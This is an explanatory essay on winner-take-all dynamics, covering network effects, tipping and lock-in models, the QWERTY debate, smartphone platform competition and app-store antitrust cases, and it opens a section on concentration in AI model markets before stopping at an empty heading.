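# Winner-take-all dynamics in AI markets and military power

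## What makes a market or a contest winner-take-all?

In a winner-take-all market or contest, a small lead in performance or timing brings most or all of the reward. Economists developed the idea to explain why a few musicians and athletes earn many times more than rivals who are nearly as good. They later applied it to technology markets, where one or two firms often end up with most of the customers. Students of war ask a related question: why some rivalries end with one side able to impose its will, while others stay balanced for generations. In the 2020s, companies, governments and researchers began asking whether artificial intelligence will be winner-take-all, and whether the leader could turn its lead into lasting economic, military or political power. Much of that argument rests on mechanisms that economists worked out decades earlier by studying telephones, typewriters and railways.

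### Rewards that depend on rank

Sherwin Rosen gave the standard account in a 1981 article, *The Economics of Superstars*. In some markets, buyers do not treat several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and technology lets a single performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost per listener. Where both conditions hold, the best performer can take customers from everybody else. Robert H. Frank, who wrote *The Winner-Take-All Society* with Philip Cook in 1995, quotes Rosen's example of classical music. Each instrument supports at most a few hundred full-time soloists, and the handful at the top earn far more than the second rank, although most listeners could barely hear the difference between them.

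Frank's winner-take-all markets have two features. Pay depends more on performance relative to rivals than on absolute performance, and a few people at the top collect most of it. Any contest has the first feature, including an election, a patent race or a battle. But contests differ in how much a given advantage raises the chance of winning. Economists often assume that a side with strength x beats a side with strength y with probability x^m / (x^m + y^m), where the exponent m measures how decisive relative strength is. A side that is 10% stronger than its opponent wins 52% of the time when m = 1, 72% when m = 10, and 87% when m = 20.

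People who call a field winner-take-all often fail to distinguish between how large the leader's share is, how long the leader keeps it, and whether the leader can use it to gain power elsewhere. A leader can have one of these advantages without the others. Myspace was once ahead of Facebook but lost its lead. The QWERTY layout has held nearly the whole market for English-language keyboards for more than a century, yet it gives nobody power over anyone because no firm owns it. A company with a third of the market for a part that power stations cannot run without might have more leverage than either.

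### Where increasing returns come from

Increasing returns are any process in which having more of something (users, output, data) makes getting still more easier. Several different mechanisms produce them.

Economies of scale are the oldest cause of winner-take-all markets. Average cost falls as output grows, usually because a firm spreads a large fixed cost over more units. Suppose a program costs $1 billion to develop and $1 a year per user to run. In the first year, one firm with 100 million users would spend $11 per user. Two firms with 50 million users each would spend $21 per user, because each has to pay for development. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it at lower total cost than two or more firms. Water mains are the textbook case, and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, have a partly similar cost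 structure. Even in a market like this, a second firm survives if enough customers will pay for whatever makes its product different.

Cheap development does not guarantee an even spread of rewards either. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) models a market where almost anyone can build software but users have a fixed amount of attention. New products divide the same attention, so the average return falls towards zero. If popularity also attracts further attention, a few products take most of it. Catovic cites Apple's US App Store, where the top 1% of publishers that earn any money collect about 94% of the revenue. Such concentration fits the model, but it would also fit Rosen's account, in which quality alone determines success and popularity has no effect of its own.

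A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as others use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three main kinds. A telephone is worth more when more households have one, which is a direct effect. A computer is worth more when more people own the same kind, because software companies then write more programs for it. This effect is indirect because the benefit comes through a complementary product. The third kind comes through after-sales service. Foreign carmakers at first sold poorly in part because buyers knew that few mechanics could repair the cars. Technical standards can have network effects too. A railway gains more from a track gauge as more of its neighbours adopt it (*Path Dependence*, an economic-history encyclopedia entry).

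Indirect effects often run through a platform that two groups use to reach each other, such as shoppers and merchants on a payment card, or phone owners and app developers on a mobile operating system. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole analysed such platforms in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003). A platform owner has to attract both groups, and each group's willingness to join depends on the size of the other. So the split of the price between the two sides matters as well as the total. The owner can profit by charging one side nothing, or even paying it to join, and recovering the money from the other.

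Katz and Shapiro also showed that the outcome depends on what buyers expect. In their model, each buyer will pay a basic amount, which varies from person to person, plus an extra amount that rises with the number of people the buyer expects to join the same network. Firms then decide how much to sell, and the model admits only outcomes in which the expectations turn out to be correct. A firm with a larger expected network can charge more for an otherwise identical product, which has the same effect as a cost advantage. The belief that a firm will dominate can therefore make it dominate. With the same costs and tastes, one firm may make all the sales or several may share them, depending on what buyers expect.

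Learning is another source of winner-take-all dynamics. Producers and users find faults and improvements through experience with a product, which economists call learning by using, and the improved product attracts more adopters. Aircraft designers, for example, learned a great deal from hours in the air. The digital version is the data feedback loop, in which more use yields more data, which improves the product and attracts more use. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes such a loop in its theoretical model of competition between AI models. Learning favours a particular firm only to the extent that the firm keeps the lessons to itself. If rivals can copy the improvement within months, products improve across the industry and the leader's advantage stays roughly the same.

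Switching costs are the money, time, data or habits a user loses by moving to a rival product. Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) points out that a buyer who faces them is choosing a supplier for a series of purchases. Firms therefore compete hard for the first sale, with introductory offers or prices below cost, and recover the money from customers who can no longer easily leave. Farrell and Klemperer call this competition "for the market", rather than in it. In the simplest models the early bargains fully compensate buyers for the later high prices, but Farrell and Klemperer doubt that this usually happens in practice.

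Switching costs prolong a firm's lead more reliably than they increase it. An established firm that has to charge everyone the same price may keep that price high to profit from its captive customers, which leaves new customers to smaller rivals. Farrell and Klemperer note that large firms then tend to lose market share to small ones. Network effects don't limit a lead in this way, because each new user makes the leader's product more valuable to the next.

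### A worked example of tipping

Tipping is the point at which a market shared by several rivals starts shifting towards one of them on its own. A simple calculation shows when this happens.

Two products, A and B, cost the same and sit at opposite ends of a line one unit long. Users are spread evenly along the line according to taste, and each loses t for every unit of distance between personal taste and the chosen product. Each also gains a network benefit of b multiplied by the product's expected share. If users expect A to have share s, a user at distance x from A prefers A as long as

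b·s − t·x > b·(1 − s) − t·(1 − x).

The user who is exactly indifferent marks the boundary between the two products, so A's actual share is

1/2 + b(2s − 1) / (2t).

Now let users expect A to have 52%, look at the result, revise their expectations to match it and choose again.

| Round | A's share if b/t = 1.5 | A's share if b/t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting expectation | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 53% | 51% |
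| 2 | 54.5% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 56.75% | 50.25% |
| 4 | 60.1% | 50.1% |
| 8 | 100% | 50.0% |

Each round multiplies A's lead over an even split by b/t. If the network benefit (b) is greater than the drawback of using a less suitable product (t), any lead grows until A has everyone. If it is smaller, the lead shrinks toward zero. Both markets have a network effect and start at 52%, so predicting the outcome requires knowing b/t, not just whether a network effect exists or how large the early lead is.

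The calculation leaves out price competition, users who take both products, new products and the cost of switching between rounds. It can be extended to give one side an advantage. Suppose that t is $10, b is $15 and B already has the whole market. A newcomer offers a product that is better or cheaper by an amount q. This adds a term, q/(2t), to the share formula, and the newcomer wins its first customers only if q exceeds b − t, which is $5. An advantage worth $4 therefore wins nobody, while one worth $6 wins 5% of users in the first round, 12.5% in the second, and eventually all of them. This is why a dominant position built on network effects can look secure for years and then collapse quickly.

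### How chance can pick the winner

The example does not explain how A reached its initial 52%. Alfred Marshall faced the same problem in his *Principles of Economics* (1890). He argued that if several firms all have falling costs, one will take the market, but he could say only that it would be the one that got the first good start. W. Brian Arthur developed a theory of the problem, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in a widely cited article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

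Arthur imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an obsolete one. People choose between them one after another and keep what they chose. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. A technology's payoff to either type rises with the number of people who have adopted it. An observer knows all of this except the order in which people will choose, which depends on many small events, such as whose old machine breaks first.

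At first every R-type takes A and every S-type takes B, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each arrival. Eventually one technology gets far enough ahead that its extra payoff outweighs the other type's natural preference. From then on both types choose the leader, and its lead can only grow. Mathematicians call the threshold where this happens an absorbing barrier.

Suppose, for illustration, that S-types switch to A once A is 10 adopters ahead, and that R-types, who have stronger preferences, switch to B only once B is 30 ahead. By the standard result for random walks, A has a 75% chance of taking the market (30 divided by 40), and the market is decided after 300 adoptions on average. An observer who knows that one technology will win and predicts A will still be wrong a quarter of the time.

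Under diminishing returns, by contrast, a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, where builders use the best dam sites first. Whenever one technology gets ahead, both types of adopter turn to the other, and the market settles at an even split regardless of who arrives first. Arthur found four properties under increasing returns that are absent under diminishing returns: the winner may be the worse technology in the long run, small taxes or subsidies cannot dislodge it, knowing costs and tastes is not enough to predict it, and early accidents do not average out.

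He concluded that a government would struggle to keep two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy to the laggard has no effect and a large one lets it take over the market. The $4 and $6 advantages above work the same way.

How well the model applies to real markets depends on its assumptions. In the model, nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut prices to win early adopters or keep improvements secret. Adopters also cannot delay their choice to see which technology is winning. Arthur wrote in the 1989 article that rational expectations about later adopters' choices can make lock-in worse. But he had noted in 1983 that both technologies can survive if the gains from learning run out and payoffs level off.

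Feedback also has to be strong enough. Suppose an urn holds one red and one white ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Each red ball added makes further red draws more likely, which is a form of increasing returns, yet the urn does not end up all red or all white. The mixture settles at a proportion set by the early draws, and every proportion is equally likely. One colour takes over with certainty only if the advantage of being ahead grows more than proportionally with the lead. A real market with weak feedback could likewise end up with several survivors, stable but unequal shares, and a ranking that depends a good deal on luck.

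### What stops a market from tipping

Varied tastes, which the worked example measures by t, are the simplest reason a market might not become winner-take-all. In practice, these tastes include differences in buyers' circumstances. Arthur recounts that two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, shared the industry into the 1920s. Manufacturers had access to different cotton, and the ring was more efficient but needed a narrow range of grades, while the mule could handle a wider range.

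Multi-homing means using or supplying several rival platforms at once. A person with two messaging apps on one phone can reach the users of both, so the size of either network is no reason to give up the other. Likewise, if developers write every program for two competing operating systems, the larger system has no advantage in software. Multi-homing protects rivals only while it takes little extra money or work, such as paying for a second subscription or writing a program twice.

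Interoperability directly reduces the network effect. In the worked example, suppose users of each product can reach a fraction f of the other product's users. The effective network benefit then shrinks from b to b(1 − f). With b/t at 1.5, the market stops tipping once f passes one third, so fairly modest links between networks can be enough to prevent tipping. Katz and Shapiro reached a stronger result for full compatibility. With one common network, no firm's product is worth more than another's, and their model has a single outcome in which all firms have equal shares.

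Firms able to provide compatibility may not want it. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose it even where society would gain, while small firms tend to favour it even in some cases where its costs exceed its benefits. Farrell and Klemperer also conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and they cautiously favour policies that encourage compatibility. But incompatibility can also make competition fiercer, because firms are then fighting for the whole market at once.

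When a supplier runs short of capacity, such as dam sites, skilled staff, electricity or factory space, each new customer costs more to serve than the last, and rivals take the customers it cannot supply. A firm with an excellent product may therefore hold a small share for years because it cannot make enough. Rosen's star, for example, can sell unlimited recordings but can give only a limited number of live concerts.

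Technical change can disperse a market or entrench its leader, depending on how much of the leader's advantage carries over from one generation of products to the next. A new generation can give a challenger the advantage it needs to get past the b − t threshold, and frequent generations give challengers frequent chances. But the incumbent may build the next generation first, using profits and know-how from the current one.

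### The dispute over QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard became the most famous example of Arthur's claim that a market can settle on the worse option. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) recounts its history. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming, and E. Remington and Sons took over manufacture in 1873. Sales were poor. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with the layout, and engineers were already building typewriters that did not jam in the same way. Some of these had a rival "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

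When touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, its teachers had adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the most common layout. David stresses that manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, while retraining typists was expensive. So between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines gave in and offered QWERTY. David concluded that competition had driven the industry too early into "standardization on the wrong system".

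The evidence that QWERTY was the wrong standard came mainly from comparisons with the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in speed from switching to Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. He also cited an Apple advertisement's claim that people could type 20–40% faster with Dvorak.

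*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards. It found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's design and judged QWERTY about as good as any alternative. Three ergonomic studies cited in the dispute put Dvorak's average advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, which is small compared with the advertised figures and might not justify relearning to type. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) went further and argued that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David replied that the critics had misunderstood his view's implications for policy.

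Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about typing speed, and QWERTY is weak evidence that markets settle on inferior products. But David could still be right that a small early lead, magnified by training and compatibility, explains why almost everyone ended up with one layout, even if another would have worked about as well. For anyone worried about power, the winner's quality matters less, because a firm that wins with the best product can be as hard to dislodge as one that got lucky.

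### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10% give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly gives 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms gives a figure near zero. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies treated any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

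Very different markets can have the same index value. A market where the leader has 50% and five rivals have 10% each also scores 3,000. How the analyst defines the market affects the value too, since a firm with most electric van sales may have only a small share of all van sales. Multi-homing makes market shares harder to measure, because a customer who uses two services may be counted once, twice or in proportion to use, depending on the method.

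A single index reading also doesn't show whether the leader is likely to stay ahead. Two markets could both stand at 3,000 every year for a decade. In one, the same four firms keep the same ranks throughout. In the other, a new product each year lifts a different firm to 40% and pushes last year's leader down to 10%, so only there can customers expect today's leader to lose its position soon. Telling the two markets apart requires tracking each firm's share over time, along with evidence on how many customers switch, how many use more than one supplier, and what a newcomer would have to offer to win its first users.

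## Why did smartphones end up with two platforms?

Apple's iOS and Google's Android run almost all the world's smartphones. At the start of 2007, neither was available on a phone. Within about five years they had displaced every earlier leader, and they have dominated the market since. The table shows each system's share of worldwide smartphone sales.

| System | Q4 2007 | Q4 2008 | Q4 2010 | Q4 2012 | 2017 | Q2 2026 |
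|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian | 62.3% | 47.1% | 32.3% | 1.2% | – | – |
| BlackBerry | 10.9% | 19.5% | 14.6% | 3.5% | – | – |
| Windows | 11.9% | 12.4% | 3.4% | 3.0% | – | – |
| iOS | 5.2% | 10.7% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 14.0% | 20% |
| Android | 0% | about 1.7% | 30.5% | 69.7% | 85.9% | 75% |
| HarmonyOS | – | – | – | – | – | 5% |

The 2007 and 2008 figures come from the market-research firm Gartner (2009), the 2010 and 2012 figures from its later releases, and the 2017 figures from Gartner (2018). Android's 2008 share is a rough Gartner estimate reported in ITPro's *Nokia's smartphone lead starts to slip*. The last column comes from Counterpoint Research, which may classify phones differently.

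### How the early leaders fell

Symbian ran on phones from Nokia and several other manufacturers. Research In Motion, a Canadian firm, sold BlackBerry phones to people who wanted email and a physical keyboard. Microsoft licensed Windows Mobile to phone makers.

Apple released the iPhone in June 2007, with a large touchscreen and a browser that could show ordinary web pages. In its first full quarter it outsold every smartphone in North America except the BlackBerry, according to a study commissioned by its competitor Symbian (Elmer-DeWitt, 2007). Its worldwide share was still small, at 2.7% of units in 2007 and 8.2% in 2008 (Directions on Microsoft, 2009). Apple opened the App Store in July 2008, and the first Android phone went on sale that October.

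The incumbents could see little sign of their decline in sales figures. BlackBerry sales grew 85% in the year to the end of 2008. In 2009, Symbian still had 46.9% of sales against the iPhone's 14.4%, according to the Gartner figures in Fortune (2010). Three years later, Symbian had almost disappeared.

One reason is that most future customers had not yet bought a smartphone. In mid-2008, smartphones made up only 11% of mobile phone sales (Wireless and Mobile News, 2008). People bought about 139 million smartphones in 2008 and 1.54 billion in 2017. Apple and the Android manufacturers could therefore take most of the market without persuading many Symbian owners to switch.

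Symbian's apps also gave phone owners little reason to stay. The telecoms blog 3G4G reported 7,888 native Symbian apps from outside developers in 2007, but buyers had no single convenient shop for them. In terms of the earlier worked example, the network benefit b was small and the newcomers' quality advantage q was large. App stores then made b much larger, which made it harder for later platforms to compete.

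### Windows Phone as a test

In February 2011 Nokia's chief executive, Stephen Elop, sent his staff a memo comparing the company to a man on a burning oil platform who must jump into icy water. He argued that rivals were taking Nokia's customers with ecosystems of software, developers and services, and that better handsets alone wouldn't stop them. Days later Nokia announced that it would adopt Microsoft's new Windows Phone system for its main smartphones. The first of these phones didn't go on sale until that autumn, and in the meantime buyers and developers knew that Symbian had no future. Symbian's market share fell from 32.3% at the end of 2010 to 11.7% a year later. That fits Katz and Shapiro's point about expectations, although Symbian was already losing share before the announcement.

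Windows Phone needed users to attract developers and developers to attract users. Suppose an app costs $300,000 to rewrite and maintain for a third system and earns $1 per user. An app that 10% of phone owners install breaks even once the system has 3 million owners, while one that only 2% install needs 15 million. A new platform can therefore get the most popular apps fairly early and still lack thousands of others, such as those of a local bank or a bus company. Each potential buyer would miss a different few of these, and many buy another phone as a result.

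Microsoft had the money to address this problem through both phones and apps. It paid Nokia $250 million a quarter in platform support, and in 2014 it bought Nokia's phone business for about $7.2 billion. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that Microsoft was financing Windows Phone versions of well-known apps, which their makers estimated would cost between $60,000 and $600,000 each. In 2013, Microsoft also offered developers $100 for each new app, up to a limit.

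By 2014 the Windows Phone store had more than 300,000 apps, about a quarter as many as either rival. But several apps that people specifically wanted were late or missing. Instagram arrived in late 2013, three years after its iPhone version. Snapchat never released an official app. Google did not make a full YouTube app, and when Microsoft built one in 2013, Google blocked it for breaking YouTube's terms. Microsoft could pay a developer to make the first version of an app, but the developer still needed enough users to justify updating it.

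Windows Phone reached about 10% of sales in the five largest western European markets in 2013, but never more than about 4% worldwide. Joe Belfiore, a Microsoft executive, said in 2017 that the company had paid developers and even written apps for them, but the "volume of users is too low for most companies to invest". By Gartner's count, sales of all systems other than Android and iOS fell from 11.3 million phones in 2016 to 1.5 million in 2017.

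Windows Phone had other problems besides network effects. It went on sale three years after the iPhone. Microsoft built it without support for Windows Mobile apps, and in 2012 did not let owners of the first Windows Phones upgrade to the next version. Google, a competitor, refused to supply YouTube, a vital app. A better-run third platform might have done better, but BlackBerry's new system of 2013 and Mozilla's Firefox OS also failed, and it is hard to think of a challenger better funded than Microsoft.

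### Why two survived

Apple and Google both survived a strong network effect that might have left one winner, partly because they sell to different buyers. Apple makes all iPhones itself and sells them at high prices. Google licenses Android to any manufacturer, charges nothing for the basic system, and earns its money from advertising and the Play Store. Dozens of manufacturers compete to sell Android phones at every price. GSMA Intelligence's *Platforms in play* puts Android at around 80% of active smartphone connections and iOS at 17%, and attributes the gap to this difference in price range.

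The split between Android and iOS varies with income. In the second quarter of 2026, Android had 91% of sales in India, while in the United States iOS had 51% and Android 49%, according to Counterpoint Research. The American figure swings with Apple's autumn launches, and iOS had 69% in the last quarter of 2025. In the model of tipping, low-income buyers have a high t, because someone with $150 to spend cannot buy a new iPhone however many friends own one.

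The other reason is that developers multi-home, meaning they offer their apps on both systems. A second version costs money but reaches hundreds of millions more users, so every large bank, airline and social network produces both. *Demand Heterogeneity, Inframarginal Multihoming, and Platform Market Stability* (2015), by Timothy Bresnahan, Joe Orsini and Pai-Ling Yin, argues that demand is concentrated on a small number of apps whose makers supply both platforms, so neither platform gains a decisive advantage from having more of the other apps. A third platform doesn't benefit from multi-homing until it has enough users to justify the cost of a third version.

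Most people, by contrast, carry only one phone. A developer who wants to reach iPhone owners has to deal with Apple, whatever terms Google offers, and one who wants to reach Android owners has to deal with Google. The economist Mark Armstrong called this a "competitive bottleneck" in a 2006 article on two-sided markets. The platforms compete hard for phone buyers, but much less for developers, who need both. That helps explain why Apple and Google could each charge a standard 30% commission for years.

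### Who earns the money

Apple's share of the smartphone market varies widely with the measure. MobiLoud (2026), an app-building company that cites the traffic counter StatCounter, puts iOS at 31.3% of global mobile web traffic from January to September 2026, well above its share of phones sold. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, says iOS runs on under three in ten devices but accounts for nearly two-thirds of consumer spending on apps. The agency is a weak source for an exact figure, but if its estimate is roughly right, the average iPhone brings in about four times as much app spending as the average Android phone. Many developers therefore write for the iPhone first, despite its smaller audience.

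Handset profits are even more lopsided. Counterpoint estimated in early 2023 that Apple had made 18% of the smartphones shipped in 2022, received 48% of the revenue and earned 85% of the operating profit. Android manufacturers sell similar products with the same software, so competition removes much of their margin. Part of Android's value goes to Google as search and app-store income, which handset profits do not include.

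### The third system, in China

China is the exception to the two-platform outcome. Huawei's HarmonyOS had 24% of smartphone sales there in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of iOS at 18%. HarmonyOS had 5% of sales worldwide, roughly what its Chinese sales alone would produce.

Google's Play Store does not operate in mainland China. Android users there get apps from stores run by phone makers and by Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat. So when US sanctions cut Huawei's new phones off from Google's services in 2019, its customers in China lost little, while its sales abroad collapsed. Huawei also made sure its own operating system, HarmonyOS, had enough apps at first by letting it run Android apps. It removed this feature in a version released in 2024, after HarmonyOS had gained many users.

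Public authorities also helped. In 2024 Shenzhen, where Huawei is based, adopted a plan to encourage apps written specifically for HarmonyOS. Tencent released a HarmonyOS version of WeChat, which mattered because few people in China would buy a phone that could not run it. The contribution of each factor is unclear, since Huawei was already one of the country's leading phone makers and many buyers wanted to support it. But few governments have a domestic market large enough to make a separate set of apps profitable, and HarmonyOS has not yet attracted many users where Google's services are available.

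### Why the pair has lasted

The smartphone market, in which Symbian failed, has been stable since 2012. Phones have gained faster networks, better cameras and larger screens, but each improvement reached customers as a new iPhone or Android model, and none made existing apps worthless. The touchscreen had done that earlier, because software written for keypads was awkward to use on it. Nokia's experience therefore became less valuable just as millions of people were choosing their first smartphone.

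A challenger today also has few first-time buyers to win. Worldwide smartphone sales fell 11% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and most owners already have purchases, photos and habits tied to one system. A large market share has therefore protected companies much better in the mature market than it did when the market was small and growing and network effects were weak. The next change of product might still unseat both companies, as the last one unseated Nokia, but their long hold on the market shows that such changes can be more than a decade apart.

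### What the law has changed

Courts and regulators have so far done more to lower app-store commissions than to bring in competitors. The most ambitious remedy came from *Epic v. Google*. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued both Apple and Google in 2020 over their control of apps and payments. In 2023 a jury unanimously found that Google held an illegal monopoly over Android apps. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival app stores inside Google Play and to give them access to its full catalogue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*). The order directly addresses the network effect, because a new store can open with most of the apps its users want.

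Google and Epic asked the court to replace this remedy with a milder one. Nancy Rose, an MIT economist who analysed the proposal for the court, doubted that it would let rivals overcome their "long-standing network-effect disadvantage" quickly enough (quoted in Tsai, *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*, 2026). The companies withdrew the request in July 2026, but their settlement on fees and payments stayed in place (MacRumors, *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request*, 2026).

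Google began admitting rival app stores on 22 July. At a hearing in August, Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" and found only physical shops, including Walmart. Donato ordered Google to fix the search results and remove an extra installation step. By November, Google had approved one store, Aptoide Games. In *I downloaded the first third-party app store from Google Play*, Grush (2026) found it easy to install and full of familiar games, but rather redundant because many of them came from Google's own catalogue.

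The remedy's design may explain some of this. Google still collects its service fee on catalogue apps downloaded through another store, so the new store can't easily offer them for less. Google also charges each store for security and policy reviews. In July, MacRumors reported an annual fee of $5,000, but in November Grush reported $15,000, with further charges if reviews cost more than $10,000 in a month. Four months is too short to call the remedy a failure, but offering the same apps does not by itself give users a reason to leave Google's store.

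Commissions have changed more. Google's standard fee used to be 15% to 30%. According to Help Net Security's *Google changes Play Store policies after settling Epic Games dispute* (2026), the new terms set it at 20% of in-app purchases from new installs, or 15% for developers in certain programmes, and 10% of subscriptions. Developers in Europe and the United States who also use Google's billing system pay another 5%.

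In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected nine of Epic's ten claims in *Epic v. Apple* but ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple complied by allowing links, but charged a 27% commission on purchases made within seven days of a click (Thubron, 2026, *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court*). After paying a card processor, a developer would have saved almost nothing. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases.

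American developers have since been able to send customers to their own websites without paying Apple, which otherwise charges a commission of up to 30%. This may not last, because the appeals court that upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 also rejected a blanket ban on fees, and the district court still has to decide what Apple may charge. The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal against the contempt finding on 11 January 2027, according to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*. Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia have backed Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

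The European Union chose to legislate through its Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Since March 2024, the act has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones. Apple at first paired that access with a charge of €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026). A free app with 10 million installations could have owed €4.5 million a year without earning anything, so leaving Apple's standard terms was financially risky for the popular apps that a new store needed.

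In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could direct customers to outside offers. Apple (2026) then replaced the installation charge with a 5% commission on digital sales in apps distributed outside the App Store, under terms in force since 1 October 2026. For apps in the store, the standard commission is 26% with Apple's payment system, 20% with another system in the app, and 15% for purchases through an outside link, though smaller developers pay less.

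Several rival app stores have opened on European iPhones, including AltStore and the Epic Games Store. The European Commission's *DMA Review* counts them as a benefit of the law, but gives evidence of user growth only for alternative browsers and search engines. It also reports that people can now transfer an eSIM, the digital version of a SIM card, between iPhones and Android phones, which makes switching slightly easier. *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?*, by the digital-rights group EDRi, objects that Apple still controls which apps iPhone owners can use. Apple does still review every app distributed outside its store.

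The US Justice Department's case against Apple has produced no judgment on the main claims. The department sued in 2024, accusing Apple of keeping customers on the iPhone by limiting rival smartwatches, digital wallets, cloud gaming and "super apps" that combine many services. A judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025. According to MacRumors' *Apple and DOJ Hold Early Settlement Talks in iPhone Antitrust Case* (2026), the two sides were in early settlement talks by July 2026, there was no trial date, and Apple had already changed many of the disputed policies. The lawsuit may have encouraged those changes, but Apple was also under pressure from European regulators and other courts.

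In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority designated Apple and Google as having "strategic market status" in mobile platforms. The designation allows the regulator to impose rules on how the companies treat developers and users, but does not itself change their fees. Google planned to lower its charges in the UK by the end of June 2026. This is weak evidence that the designation had an effect, because Google was making the same changes in the United States and the rest of Europe after settling with Epic.

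## Do markets for AI models tip in the same way?

People stay with the iPhone or Android largely because of the apps, and AI models have no close equivalent. A company that sends questions to one model can usually send the same questions to another. But three other factors could each favour a single winner. A frontier model costs a great deal to develop, its users produce data that can improve it, and it can help its owner build the next one.

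Korinek and Vipra (2024) examined each of these forces in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper that the journal *Economic Policy* published in 2025. The market changed quickly between their drafts. In September 2023 they described one clear leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outscored the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users compare two answers and pick the better one. GPT-4 was by then 20 months old, but OpenAI's newest model was not far ahead either. Its score implied that users would prefer it to the fourth-placed model, from Anthropic, only 57.7% of the time. Prices had fallen so far that they barely covered the cost of running the models.

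Korinek and Vipra didn't conclude that the danger had passed. Many digital platforms also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses. Eventually most firms gave up, and the one or few that remained began to earn monopoly profits.

### How many developers can the market support?

Economies of scale are the clearest similarity between AI models and earlier platforms. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the result. AI models also have economies of scope, meaning that one product can serve many markets. The same model can edit text, check computer code and plan a holiday. A firm that builds a model for only one of these jobs has to compete with rivals that spread their costs over all of them.

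Running a model has substantial costs, however, which weaken economies of scale. If a firm spends $10 billion on development and $1 billion on running costs, doubling its output cuts its average cost by 45%. If its running costs are $40 billion instead, doubling output cuts average cost by only 10%.

The number of firms that can survive depends on how much the industry earns above its running costs and how much each firm must spend on development. Suppose the industry earns $60 billion a year above its running costs, and each firm must spend $10 billion a year to keep a model at the frontier. Six firms can then break even if they share the market equally. The table shows what happens if these earnings double every year while each firm's cost of staying at the frontier triples.

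| Year | Industry earnings above running costs | Cost per frontier developer | Firms that can break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60bn | $10bn | 6 |
| 1 | $120bn | $30bn | 4 |
| 2 | $240bn | $90bn | 2 |
| 3 | $480bn | $270bn | 1 |

The market becomes a natural monopoly even though it has grown to eight times its original size. If earnings tripled and costs doubled instead, the market would have room for 13 firms after two years. Korinek and Vipra reported that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled each year, but thought it was unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

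The table assumes equal shares and fixed prices, so it overstates the number of survivors. If one firm takes half of the initial $60 billion, the other half supports only three more. If the sixth firm's arrival starts a price war that halves industry earnings, only three firms in total can stay. On the other hand, investors may fund losses for years in the hope of owning the eventual winner, and a firm willing to trail the frontier may need to spend far less than $10 billion.

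Developers also choose how much to spend, so their costs depend partly on their earnings. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that where firms compete by spending more on research or advertising, a larger market can lead each firm to spend more and leave no room for additional firms. This applies to AI as long as customers will pay much more for a slightly better model. If most customers come to find cheaper models good enough, a firm gains less by outspending its rivals.

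Some companies had already dropped out by 2024. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a model developer, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that an important reason for these deals was that the market could support fewer and fewer firms. But they point out that Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. Someone with enough money could still enter the market.

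### Weak network effects and strong habits

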